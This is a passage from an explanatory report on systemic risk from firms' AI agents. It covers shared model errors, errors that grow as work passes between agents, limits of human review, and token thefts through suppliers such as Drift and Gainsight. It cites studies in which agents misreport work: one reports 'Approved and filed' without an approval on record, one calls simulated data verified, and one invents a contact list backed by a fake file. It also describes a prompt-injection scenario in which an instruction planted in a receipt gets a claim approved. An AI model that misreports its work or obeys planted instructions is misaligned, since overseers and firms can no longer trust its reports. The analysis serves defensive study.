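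Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg had worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan had proved the hiring theorem with Kleinberg, so the criticism comes from inside the field. They reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing, estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and measured how much agreement these estimates left unexplained. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On the Hugging Face data it shrank, but some remained, in a pattern that matched model families and the groups that had built them. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture in those data.

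Their other experiment points in the opposite direction. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the method found almost no excess agreement. Excess agreement appeared only as they added models from other developers. The method treats a question that every model fails as hard, and can reveal a shared blind spot only if at least one model answers correctly. A sample of very similar models can therefore look independent because the models are so similar. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so even better statistical methods could not produce a neutral measure of monoculture.

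Some of the excess in shared wrong answers remains under stricter baselines. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than this predicted. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible excess, the average was about 0.17 for pairs whose writing had the most similar structure and 0.09 for the least similar. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation between frontier models' errors barely changed. However, they measured difficulty by the errors of much weaker models, and weak and strong models may fail on different kinds of questions.

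The two sides of this dispute answer different questions about systemic risk. If thousands of travellers file a kind of claim that is hard for every model, the firms will lose money together whether or not their models have anything else in common, so the unadjusted correlation is the better guide to the size of that loss. Another model offers little protection against such claims, which is why the adjusted figure is better for judging whether choosing a different one would have helped.

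### When every firm refuses the same customer

Shared errors can also harm the same person several times. Suppose a traveller falls ill before a trip and asks the airline, the hotel and a travel insurer for her money back. Each firm's agent checks whether her doctor's letter is genuine and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of genuine letters. If the errors are independent, all three firms wrongly refuse 1 in 8,000 travellers with genuine letters. If the agents share a model and reject the same letters, for example because the letterhead is unfamiliar, all three wrongly refuse 1 in 20.

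The number of wrongful refusals is the same in both cases, but when agents share mistakes, a few people lose all their refunds instead of many people losing one each. The traveller who is refused three times will also find it harder to appeal, because the refusals look like independent judgements that her letter is false. No single firm has much reason to investigate, since each sees an ordinary error rate of 5 per cent. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this concentration of errors on the same people "outcome homogenization".

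The best data on whether different firms' agents make the same mistakes come from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, which scored applicants on online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for rejection every time. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 42 per cent would have led to that result for only about 1 person in 6,000. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

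Part of the gap may reflect real differences between applicants, which is another form of the hard-question problem. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Repeated rejections there were no more common than chance predicts. But the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so none was a weak candidate whom every firm would sensibly reject. Still, none of the real applicants in a random sample of 939 was hopeless, since each got a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models the vendor used to score them.

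The vendor's models were conventional classifiers. Kim and colleagues simulated the same problem with language models. The models ranked real résumés for 20 firms, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. Even when the firms chose their models at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had independently chosen its interviewees at random, 0.3 per cent would have got none.

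Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, 10 people end up without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A rejected candidate may well be the next employer's first choice, because the person who beat her has already taken a job. This is a good argument about jobs, but it assumes that their number is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm instead hires everyone who scores above a set threshold, a person is more likely to be hired somewhere when the firms use different algorithms. Refunds resemble the threshold case because an airline has no fixed number to give out, so the woman with the doctor's letter is no more likely to get one after another traveller succeeds.

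Another of their points applies better to agents. An unfair pattern is easier to find and correct when there is only one algorithm. If an agent supplier discovers that its model tends to reject documents with unfamiliar letterheads, it can quickly fix the fault for every client, whereas twenty models with different faults would need twenty investigations. But someone has to compare results across firms to find the pattern, and the traveller's three refusals are in three companies' separate records.

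### Do a firm's own rules and data make its agent different?

Firms rarely deploy a model without customizing it. They add a refund policy, a handbook, their own customer records and limits written in ordinary software, and any of these can prevent two firms' agents from making the same mistake. An agent cannot misapply a clause that its firm doesn't have. A fixed $200 cap on automatic refunds limits the loss equally well whether a customer tricks the model or the model makes an error on its own.

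Telling a model to behave differently seems to do much less. In *Social Chain of Thought* (2026), which used medical cases, the errors of agents with the same persona correlated at 0.69, and giving them different personas on the same model lowered the correlation only to 0.65. Hossain and colleagues expected judges with the same style of prompt to share more errors than judges with different styles, but found no difference on their main set of questions. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a related effect, in which one model is given many personas that should act differently but act mostly alike.

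*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found an exception when it gave one model the roles of advocate, subject expert and sceptic. The advocate's and the expert's errors correlated at 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the data, but on two of the data sets the sceptic's correlation with the advocate fell to 0.29 and 0.38. Changing what a model looks for may reduce shared errors more than changing its tone. If so, an airline agent told to look for reasons to pay and a hotel agent told to look for reasons to refuse would share fewer errors than two agents whose instructions only word politeness differently. This is a guess from one experiment, and either instruction would probably make for poor customer service.

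A persona is also a much smaller change than a different refund policy with different records behind it. The hiring data are closer to the case of firms with different policies and records. The vendor trained a separate model for each employer on the game results of that employer's own staff, and repeated rejection was still more common than chance would predict. One reason is that the vendor stored each applicant's results and reused them for up to 330 days, so the applicant's data stayed the same from one employer to the next. Customer service could have the same weakness if several firms' agents read a customer's history from one shared record.

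Customisation could even make agents more alike. If a supplier offers a ready-made refund handbook and most of its clients accept it with small changes, those clients' agents will share the handbook's mistakes, whichever model each client uses. How often clients do this is unclear.

Agents within a single firm can also make the same mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for agents on similar models that fail on the same inputs. If an airline has one agent check another's refunds and both use the same model, the check gives less protection than it appears to, because both agents may make the same mistake.

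These studies measured correlations in exams, forecasts, judging tasks and hiring, not in live customer service. They make shared errors among firms' agents plausible but don't give a value of *r* for the airline and the hotel. Bommasani and colleagues could study repeated rejection because one vendor identified each applicant consistently across 156 employers. A large agent supplier may hold similar logs, but it would have to match customers across client firms, which may object. Researchers could instead copy the experiment that used fictitious applications by sending the same invented claims to many firms' agents. They would then have to work out what each firm's policy entitles the claimant to, because two refusals of the same claim are a shared error only if both firms owed the money.

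## How does an error grow as work passes between agents and people?

An error can also spread because one agent acts on another's output. This happens at a hand-off, where one agent passes a task to another agent or to a person. In the refund example, the traveller paid $600 for her trip, $450 for the flight and $150 for the hotel night. Suppose she decides to take the train after the airline cancels the flight. She still needs the room, so her assistant asks the airline to refund only the flight.

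The airline's first agent, which sorts incoming requests, passes this one to the airline's refund agent with a short note saying that the airline cancelled the flight and the traveller wants a refund for her booking. "Booking" is wrong, because the booking includes the hotel. The refund agent looks up the booking, finds $600 and confirms that the rules allow a full refund after a cancellation. It then asks the hotel's agent to release the room and return the $150. The hotel's agent has never seen the traveller's message, so it has nothing to check the request against. It releases the room, and another guest takes it within the hour. The payment firm's agent receives an instruction to refund $600, marked "authorised", and credits the traveller's card.

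Only the first agent made a mistake, by getting one word wrong. At that point, anyone who noticed could have fixed it by changing the word. After the payment, someone has to find the traveller another room, charge $150 back to her card and settle which company pays if the new room costs more. So an error can grow in two ways: each further step can cause more cases to end wrong, and each wrong case can become more expensive to fix.

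### What a hand-off loses

Agents often pass tasks to each other in ordinary prose, which makes missing details easy to overlook. Reid and colleagues give the example of a worker who asks a company chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request accurately, but without a departure airport or fare class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with required fields would have exposed the gaps.

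Agents can also lose track of details within a long exchange, even without a hand-off. Reid and colleagues cite research that attributed about one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination, which includes withholding information and failing to ask for clarification.

A form does not help if two firms give the same field different meanings. The airline might use "authorised" to mean that a request satisfies the fare rules, while the payment firm takes it to mean that someone with power to spend the airline's money has approved the amount. Each agent would follow its own firm's definition correctly, but the money would go out without anyone having approved it. Timing can cause a similar problem. If the airline approves a refund at noon and the traveller accepts a replacement flight at one o'clock, a payment agent that acts at two is relying on an approval that no longer holds.

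The mismatch over "authorised" is hypothetical, but experiments have produced related failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent acted for a different person or organisation. Each agent had its own documents, passwords and instructions, and could reach the others only by message. Some of the tasks involved customer tickets or online shopping, and the models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. When agents delegated part of a task, they sometimes left out limits such as price ceilings and required approvals. Some agents acted on approvals that had lapsed. In one contract negotiation, a specialist agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead agent found no approval on record.

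No agent in these runs went back to the original source to check a factual claim by another party's agent. Some agents repeated a calculation, but they checked facts only when the system forced them to. Noticing a contradiction often made no difference. An escrow agent, whose job was to hold a buyer's money until delivery, recorded two conflicting tracking numbers but held the money indefinitely instead of refunding it.

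These simulations are the closest available evidence on refunds that cross company boundaries. They can show which failures occur, but not how often firms should expect them. The researchers also used software to label most of the records, so they may have missed some failures.

The hotel's agent should not necessarily check every request. If it asked the airline to confirm the room cancellation, the airline's agent would consult the same faulty note and confirm it. For the check to be useful, the hotel's agent would have to ask a source that does not depend on the note, in this case the traveller.

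### Five steps with a 2 per cent error each

The number of wrong cases at the end of a chain depends on how many errors each agent adds and how many inherited errors it corrects. Suppose refund requests pass through five agents, each of which turns 2 per cent of correct cases into wrong ones. If no agent corrects inherited errors, a case ends right only if all five agents handle it correctly. This happens in 0.98⁵, or 90.4 per cent, of cases, so about 9.6 per cent end wrong.

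If each agent also catches half of the errors it inherits, the share of wrong cases levels off. If *w* is the share of cases that arrive wrong, *a* the share of correct cases that an agent spoils and *c* the share of inherited errors that it catches, the share that leaves wrong is (1 − *c*)*w* + *a*(1 − *w*). With *a* at 2 per cent and *c* at 50 per cent, the share of wrong cases after each of five agents is 2.0, 3.0, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.7 per cent. It can never exceed *a*/(*a* + *c*), here 3.8 per cent, because at that level each agent catches as many errors as it adds.

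| Inherited errors that each agent catches | Wrong after 5 agents | Wrong after 20 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 33.2% | 100% |
| One in ten | 7.9% | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Half | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Catching errors can matter more than avoiding them. If every agent made half as many errors but still caught none, 4.9 per cent of cases would end wrong after five agents, compared with 3.7 per cent if agents kept their original error rate but caught half the errors.

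The calculation assumes that each agent has the same chance of catching any error, but agents that share a model are likely to miss the same errors, as the previous section showed. An agent further down the chain may also have less information to check against. The airline's refund agent could have looked up the traveller's original message, but the hotel's agent could not.

### How many inherited errors do agents catch?

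Most of the evidence on how errors grow comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers build a whole team of agents and give it one task, such as answering a question or writing a program. The agents mostly work within one system, not for separate firms, and they have no real customers.

Much of this research builds on an early study by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They examined 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. Between 41 and 86.7 per cent of runs failed, depending on the system. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor design of the system, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. In one run, an agent had the required format for a login name but did not pass it to the agent supplying the name. The second agent did not request it, and the login kept failing.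 The failure rates are out of date because the models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, but later studies still use the categories.

Categorising a failure does not show where the error came from. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about 18 per cent of the way through a run. Agents then reused the wrong information a median of five recorded times, counting reuse by the same agent, before the failure became visible. In one of the systems, a fifth of the failures began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, much as the airline's first agent did with "booking".

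In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. For example, an agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

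These figures probably understate how well agents correct errors, because the sample contains only failed runs. It leaves out every run in which an agent caught an error and the team succeeded, so it cannot be used to calculate a catch rate for the table above. Wang and colleagues also used a language model, Claude, to annotate the runs, and they have not yet compared its annotations with human annotations.

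Planting an error on purpose avoids the problem of studying only failures. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a team of agents one false claim and counted how many came to repeat it or rely on it. They tried four ways of connecting the agents, and by the end 82 to 100 per cent of agents had adopted the claim.

They describe the spread with an epidemic model. In each round, an agent picks up the claim from each affected neighbour with probability β and drops it with probability δ. In its early stages, the claim spreads if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. For *n* agents that all read one another's messages, ρ is *n* − 1. In the version of the model that fitted best, δ was between 0 and 2.5 per cent, so agents almost never abandoned the claim. In a strict one-way chain like the refund, ρ is zero because the error cannot return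 to an agent that has already passed it on, but it can still reach the last agent.

An error does more damage when every agent reads it directly. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of organising a team of agents, using three of Alibaba's Qwen models and questions based on Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when only one agent received false information, and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did. A mistake in a shared customer record resembles the second case. If the airline and the hotel both read the same wrong entry, their agents will agree with each other, and checking one against the other will not reveal the error.

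Some chains of agents reduce errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports on 500 chains of two or three agents, in which each agent after the first revised the earlier answers on topics such as photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for false or unsupported claims. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 after the first agent to 0.27 after the last. Of the claims tracked between agents, the agents corrected 35 per cent, passed on errors in 21 per cent and made 7 per cent worse. They also deleted 11 per cent and introduced errors into about 4 per cent that had been right, which helps to explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

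Some of that improvement reflects the choice of models. The published averages suggest that the three-agent chains in the main test always began with GPT-5.3 and ended with Llama 3, which had the best score of the three models. But revising earlier answers also seems to have helped, because when the researchers varied the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33, better than the 0.42 it scored when it answered first. If refund agents caught 35 per cent of inherited errors, the five-step chain would end with 4.9 per cent of cases wrong.

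Refund agents may not do as well as the agents in these chains, which had the advantage of seeing the original question and every earlier answer, and could also check a claim about photosynthesis against what their models had learned in training. No model learns in training whether a particular traveller wants to keep her hotel room, so later agents depend on earlier ones for facts like that. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

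### Why a team may check less than a single agent

Agents sometimes leave errors alone even when they have all the information they need. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the synthetic patient records provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers.

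The teams wrote programs that were less safe than the single agents' programs. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models. On another task, building a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. A firm therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from the team's results on a different task.

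Transcripts from the sepsis task suggest that teams did worse because they checked and corrected their work less. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. The explanation is weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap with only one model.

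Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most effective change was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it.

The same thing could happen with the refund. The airline's agent applies the fare rules, the hotel's agent releases a room on request, and the payment firm's agent credits the right card. Each does its part properly, but none checks that the traveller gets the refund she asked for and has a place to sleep. In the experiment, a single manager could put one agent in charge of the whole result. The three companies have no common manager, so they would have to agree on which of them takes charge. The gap may be wider between firms than within a team, but that is still a guess, since the experiment covered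 only teams built on one developer's models.

### When the case reaches a person

Many firms rely on employees to correct their agents' errors, but employees can correct only the cases they receive. Agents tend to pass on cases that look difficult, and the traveller's refund looked easy because it involved a cancelled flight, a valid booking and a rule that allowed full repayment. Suppose that 9.6 per cent of cases are wrong, that agents pass one case in ten to an employee, and that wrong cases are no more likely to be passed on than correct ones. Even if employees fix 80 per cent of the errors they see, the share of wrong cases falls only to 8.8 per cent.

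If the employee gets only the agent's summary, she also gets its mistaken word, "booking". To find the mistake, she needs the traveller's original message, and to repair it she also needs to know what the airline's agent asked the hotel and the payment firm to do. A summary leaves out such details to save time.

Reid and colleagues warn that agents can act faster than people can review their actions. An employee who has to approve 200 refunds in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. That is enough time to check that the amount matches the booking, but not to read a long conversation and call the hotel. If the agent is nearly always right, she may also get used to approving whatever it proposes, a habit that psychologists call automation bias.

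An employee who finds the error still needs the power to fix it. The airline's staff can change the airline's records, but they cannot take back a room that the hotel has given to another guest. Experiments with agents suggest that authority matters. In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues also required programmers to report safety concerns to the project manager, who could read the team's files but not edit them. This did not close the gap, but a safety lead who could edit everything often did. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe a case in which one agent marked a malicious software package as blocked, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. People may behave differently, but an airline employee who can only leave a comment for another department also lacks the authority to fix the error.

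Incident notices from live customer service give some evidence of how many cases reach staff. That number can rise with little warning, as it did with Intercom's agent Fin in February 2026. The notices do not show whether the cases arrived with enough context or how often staff corrected the agent. A firm could measure both by sampling hand-offs and recording how often staff had to ask the customer to repeat something and how often staff reversed the agent's decision.

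A correction also has to last. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies work together on shared projects. In mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude model to look it up. The Claude model created an empty file whose name made it look like an export of the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. The false belief survived in the agents' memories and shared files, and using models from different developers did not prevent this.

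The airline could make the same mistake with the traveller. Suppose an employee finds her another room but does not correct the note. If she later claims the extra cost of that room, the agent handling her claim will find a record that she asked for a refund of the whole booking, and it may refuse to pay.

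## How can one break-in reach hundreds of firms?

A thief who breaks into one supplier may also be able to use its connections to reach every firm it serves. The best-documented case involved Drift, an AI sales chat agent that many firms had on their websites. In August 2025, intruders used access tokens stolen from Drift's owner, Salesloft, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Google analyst Austin Larsen said over 700 organisations were potentially affected.

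### The Drift theft

The break-in began months before the theft. According to the security notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores program code, between March and June 2025. The intruder copied code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems, then entered Drift's AWS account and took the tokens that linked Drift to its customers' other software. When CyberScoop reported on the investigation that September, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

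Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the intruders then exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between about 8 and 18 August. They searched support cases, customer accounts, user details and sales opportunities. A program automated the theft for each firm, so each additional victim took little extra work.

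Cloudflare, one of the victims, published a detailed timeline (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent parts of the next two days finding out what the account held, how support staff handled cases and how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August the intruder returned from a different internet address, copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and then deleted the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

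### Why the victims' own defences did not help

A firm often connects an agent to its customer records through a standard called OAuth. An administrator signs in once and approves a set of permissions, and the platform that holds the records issues tokens to the agent's supplier. The supplier's software can then use those permissions without anyone signing in again. An access token may expire quickly, but it often comes with a refresh token, which can obtain new ones. According to Oasis Security's *The Gainsight - Salesforce OAuth Incident*, a refresh token often lasts up to 90 days, and a stolen one can be as useful as a stolen long-term password.

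Each of the thieves' requests carried a valid token with permissions that the firm had granted. The thieves didn't need a password or one-time code, because the firms' administrators had already signed in when they installed Drift. The requests also went straight to Salesforce, so the firms' own firewalls could not block them. According to SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026), Microsoft stressed that such attacks abused trusted connections and did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce.

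Even companies that sell security products were among the victims. Palo Alto Networks confirmed in *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) that the theft had reached its customer-records platform, though not its products.

The one visible difference between the thieves' requests and Drift's was the internet addresses they came from. Drift's traffic came from a known set of addresses, and Salesloft later told customers to treat successful connections from anywhere else as suspect. Checking addresses in advance might have stopped much of the theft. A later section covers this and other limits on tokens.

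### How Salesloft and Salesforce shut off the connection

Because Salesloft held the tokens for all of Drift's customers, one break-in exposed them all at once. For the same reason, Salesloft and Salesforce were able to cancel all the tokens for the Salesforce connection at once on 20 August. Google said the attacks then stopped. The victims found out later. Cloudflare heard nothing until 23 August, six days after the export, and notified its own affected customers on 2 September.

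The first shut-off was too narrow. Salesloft had told customers that the problem affected only those who connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift Email. It said they had used these tokens on 9 August to read e-mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. Elastic, a software company whose Salesforce account was unaffected, found that Drift Email had exposed one of its e-mail accounts.

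According to Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025), the company also disabled its connection to Drift on 28 August and, later that day, its connections to all of Salesloft's products. It restored the others on 7 September but kept Drift disconnected. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, which removed the chat agent from all its customers' websites. The theft therefore also caused an outage for firms that had lost no data. Salesloft has since announced that it will gradually retire Drift.

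Estimates of the damage vary. Salesforce described the victims as "a small number of customers", while teiss, a security news site, puts the theft at 1.5 billion records from roughly 760 companies. Salesforce's description and Google's figure of over 700 may both be fair, because Salesforce has very many customers and Google counted firms that were only potentially affected.

### Passwords in the support tickets

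Larsen and colleagues judged that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. The thieves searched the stolen data for passwords, keys to AWS accounts and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support cases can contain credentials because customers sometimes paste in keys and logs when they ask for help. Cloudflare found 104 tokens for its own services in the support cases stolen from it. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity linked to them.

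A firm that had never used Drift could therefore lose a key through Drift if it had once pasted that key into a message to Cloudflare. The theft would become a cascade if the thieves used the key to enter that firm's systems and found more keys there.

There is little evidence that the theft spread this way. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the intruder tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The token may have come from another Drift victim, but it was invalid. As of late August, Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in its current investigations. But some thieves wait much longer to use what they steal, as a later case involving Gainsight showed.

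### How much of the harm was due to AI?

Almost all of the direct harm came from the ordinary standing access that Drift held. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the thieves tricked Drift's model or that the agent made a bad decision. If a calendar program had held the same permissions, stealing its tokens would have exposed the same data.

Sophos (2025), another security company, used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce, which it said significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. In a later case, thieves used similar tokens held by Klue in much the same way, although Klue sells market intelligence to sales teams rather than a customer-facing agent.

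AI contributed indirectly, by giving firms a reason to create such connections, since an agent can't look up an order without access to customer records. Agents may also need broader permissions than Drift did. The Drift thieves copied data, but a thief with a token for the airline's refund agent might be able to send money. If thieves stole such tokens from a supplier with hundreds of clients, they could cause direct financial losses at all of them within hours. None of the cases described here went that far.

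### Gainsight and the eight-year-old token

In November 2025, thieves used tokens issued for Salesforce's connection to Gainsight, which sells software that helps businesses keep their customers. On 19 November, Salesforce noticed requests that used Gainsight's tokens but did not come from Gainsight's internet addresses. It cancelled all active tokens for the connection. According to Oasis Security, Google said the theft may have affected more than 200 Salesforce accounts.

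Gainsight's chief technology officer, Prem Parameswaran, later published the company's account. People claiming to be the attackers had sent Mandiant a file of 285 tokens, the oldest from October 2017 and the newest from August 2023. The attackers had tested about 250 tokens on 22 October 2025 to see which still worked, and used the working ones between 16 and 19 November.

By then, only about 23 per cent of the 285 tokens still existed in Gainsight's systems, because customers had replaced the others over time. Parameswaran concluded that the set had leaked at least two years earlier. The investigators could not establish where the leak happened, and Gainsight's logs went back only one year. But according to teiss, the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have reached 285 Salesforce accounts with secrets from the Drift theft. The age of the tokens makes that less likely, although both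 explanations could be true if the data stolen through Drift included an old file of tokens.

Parameswaran blamed tokens that stayed valid for too long, which he said was common across the industry. A firm could therefore be at risk from a connection that an employee approved in 2017 and nobody had looked at since. Gainsight now replaces its tokens every few hours.

### The break-ins of 2026

The Klue theft shows that thieves need little time. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, an intruder used a stolen GitHub credential on 11 June 2026 to add code to the service that runs Klue's integrations. The code collected the tokens for customers' accounts at Salesforce and elsewhere. Salesforce warned Klue the next day, and Klue shut down the affected software and replaced the credentials that morning.

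The response was far quicker than in the Drift case, where the thieves had at least 12 days, but it came too late for several firms. According to CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, the theft exposed Salesforce data from four technology companies, Huntress, Recorded Future, Tanium and Jamf. In the same article, the security company ReliaQuest describes a burst of nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes. Huntress traced the break-in to a credential that Klue had created for an experimental integration and did not cancel when it abandoned the integration. According to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, the thieves also reached customer data on other platforms, including HubSpot and Gong, and then demanded money from the affected firms.

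Composio is more closely tied to AI because it connects agents to other software. In May 2026, Composio (2026) disclosed that someone had gained access to some of its internal systems. In *The Composio Breach*, Kapoor (2026) put the theft at about 5,241 API keys, which work much like access tokens, and 5,001 tokens for GitHub accounts. The number of affected firms may be much smaller, since one firm can hold many keys.

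The response also disrupted Composio's customers. Composio deleted older API keys on 23 May, and customers who had not yet created new ones lost service until they did. Mintlify, which had used Composio to connect its Slack agent to other services, switched off the affected features and cancelled the related credentials, although it had found no sign of compromise in its own systems.

A connection can also exist without the firm having decided to buy anything. Context.ai let people use agents to build presentations and documents in a suite that its *Security Update* (2026) describes as aimed at consumers. An employee of Vercel, a web infrastructure company, had linked the suite to a work Google account. According to Arcade, which also sells agent integrations, an intruder stole that employee's token from Context.ai, used it to enter Vercel's systems, and read settings belonging to some of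 Vercel's customers. *Vercel Breach Originated From an Employee's AI Tool* (Alger, 2026) reports that Vercel believed the damage was confined to a "limited subset of customers".

Arcade also reports that Context.ai told one customer about its break-in in March, but learned only from Vercel's later investigation that the damage was wider. In the Drift, Gainsight and Klue cases, Salesforce could see requests to many firms' accounts at once, while each victim could see only those to its own. A later section discusses proposals for firms to share such reports.

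Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported three more break-ins in November and described hackers harvesting tokens for AI services. Such tokens can let a thief run models at someone else's expense. If the thief uses up a supplier's allowance, that supplier's agents could stop working for every client, though this is conjecture.

### When the agent itself is tricked

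An attacker who cannot steal a token may be able to trick an agent that already has one. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the agent reads and mistakes for an instruction. The airline's rules, the traveller's message and any attached document all reach the model as text. Developers can label these parts and train the model to follow only the airline's rules, but it may still treat a sentence in the document as an instruction.

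Suppose someone plants an instruction in a receipt, telling any agent that reads it to approve the claim. If the airline's agent follows the instruction, the airline pays one refund it doesn't owe. The agent's permissions limit the damage, so an agent that can only answer questions can't pay anyone, although it might reveal information.

The instruction could also reach another firm if the airline's agent copied it into the customer record that the hotel's agent also reads. The hotel may have designed its agent to treat uploaded documents with caution but to trust entries from a partner, and the copied instruction would look like one of those entries. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. In this case, the hotel could not inspect the original receipt, and the airline had no control over what the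 hotel's agent did with the record.

The instruction keeps spreading only if agents obey it and copy it to places where other agents will read it. Suppose one in ten agents that read it does both, and each copy reaches five more agents. The branching ratio is then 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the spread soon dies out. If each copy reaches 20 agents, the ratio is 2, and the instruction can spread until it runs out of new agents to reach or someone removes it. A shared customer system could raise the ratio because many agents read the same records.

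That calculation treats the agents' responses as independent. If the 20 agents use the same model, a wording that fools one is more likely to fool the others, and an attacker needs to find only one such wording. Differences in the firms' instructions and permissions would reduce the effect, but a firm that tests only its own agent can't tell by how much.

The spread of injected instructions between firms' customer-facing agents is still conjecture. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the planted false claim spread to most agents, but it was not an instruction, and all the agents worked in one team. The companies' accounts of the Drift, Gainsight and Klue thefts do not mention prompt injection.

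People do plant instructions in public text that agents read. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, researchers counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed. Measuring that would require knowing what agents did after reading the posts, and much of that activity would happen in private accounts or on their owners' computers. To show that an instruction spread, researchers would also have to trace it between agents that obeyed it.

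The number of successes could be zero, or it could be higher than 506, because many agents can read the same post. A firm can keep its agent off Moltbook, but a customer-service agent still has to read messages from strangers.

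## Can agents that react to one another destabilise a market or a service?

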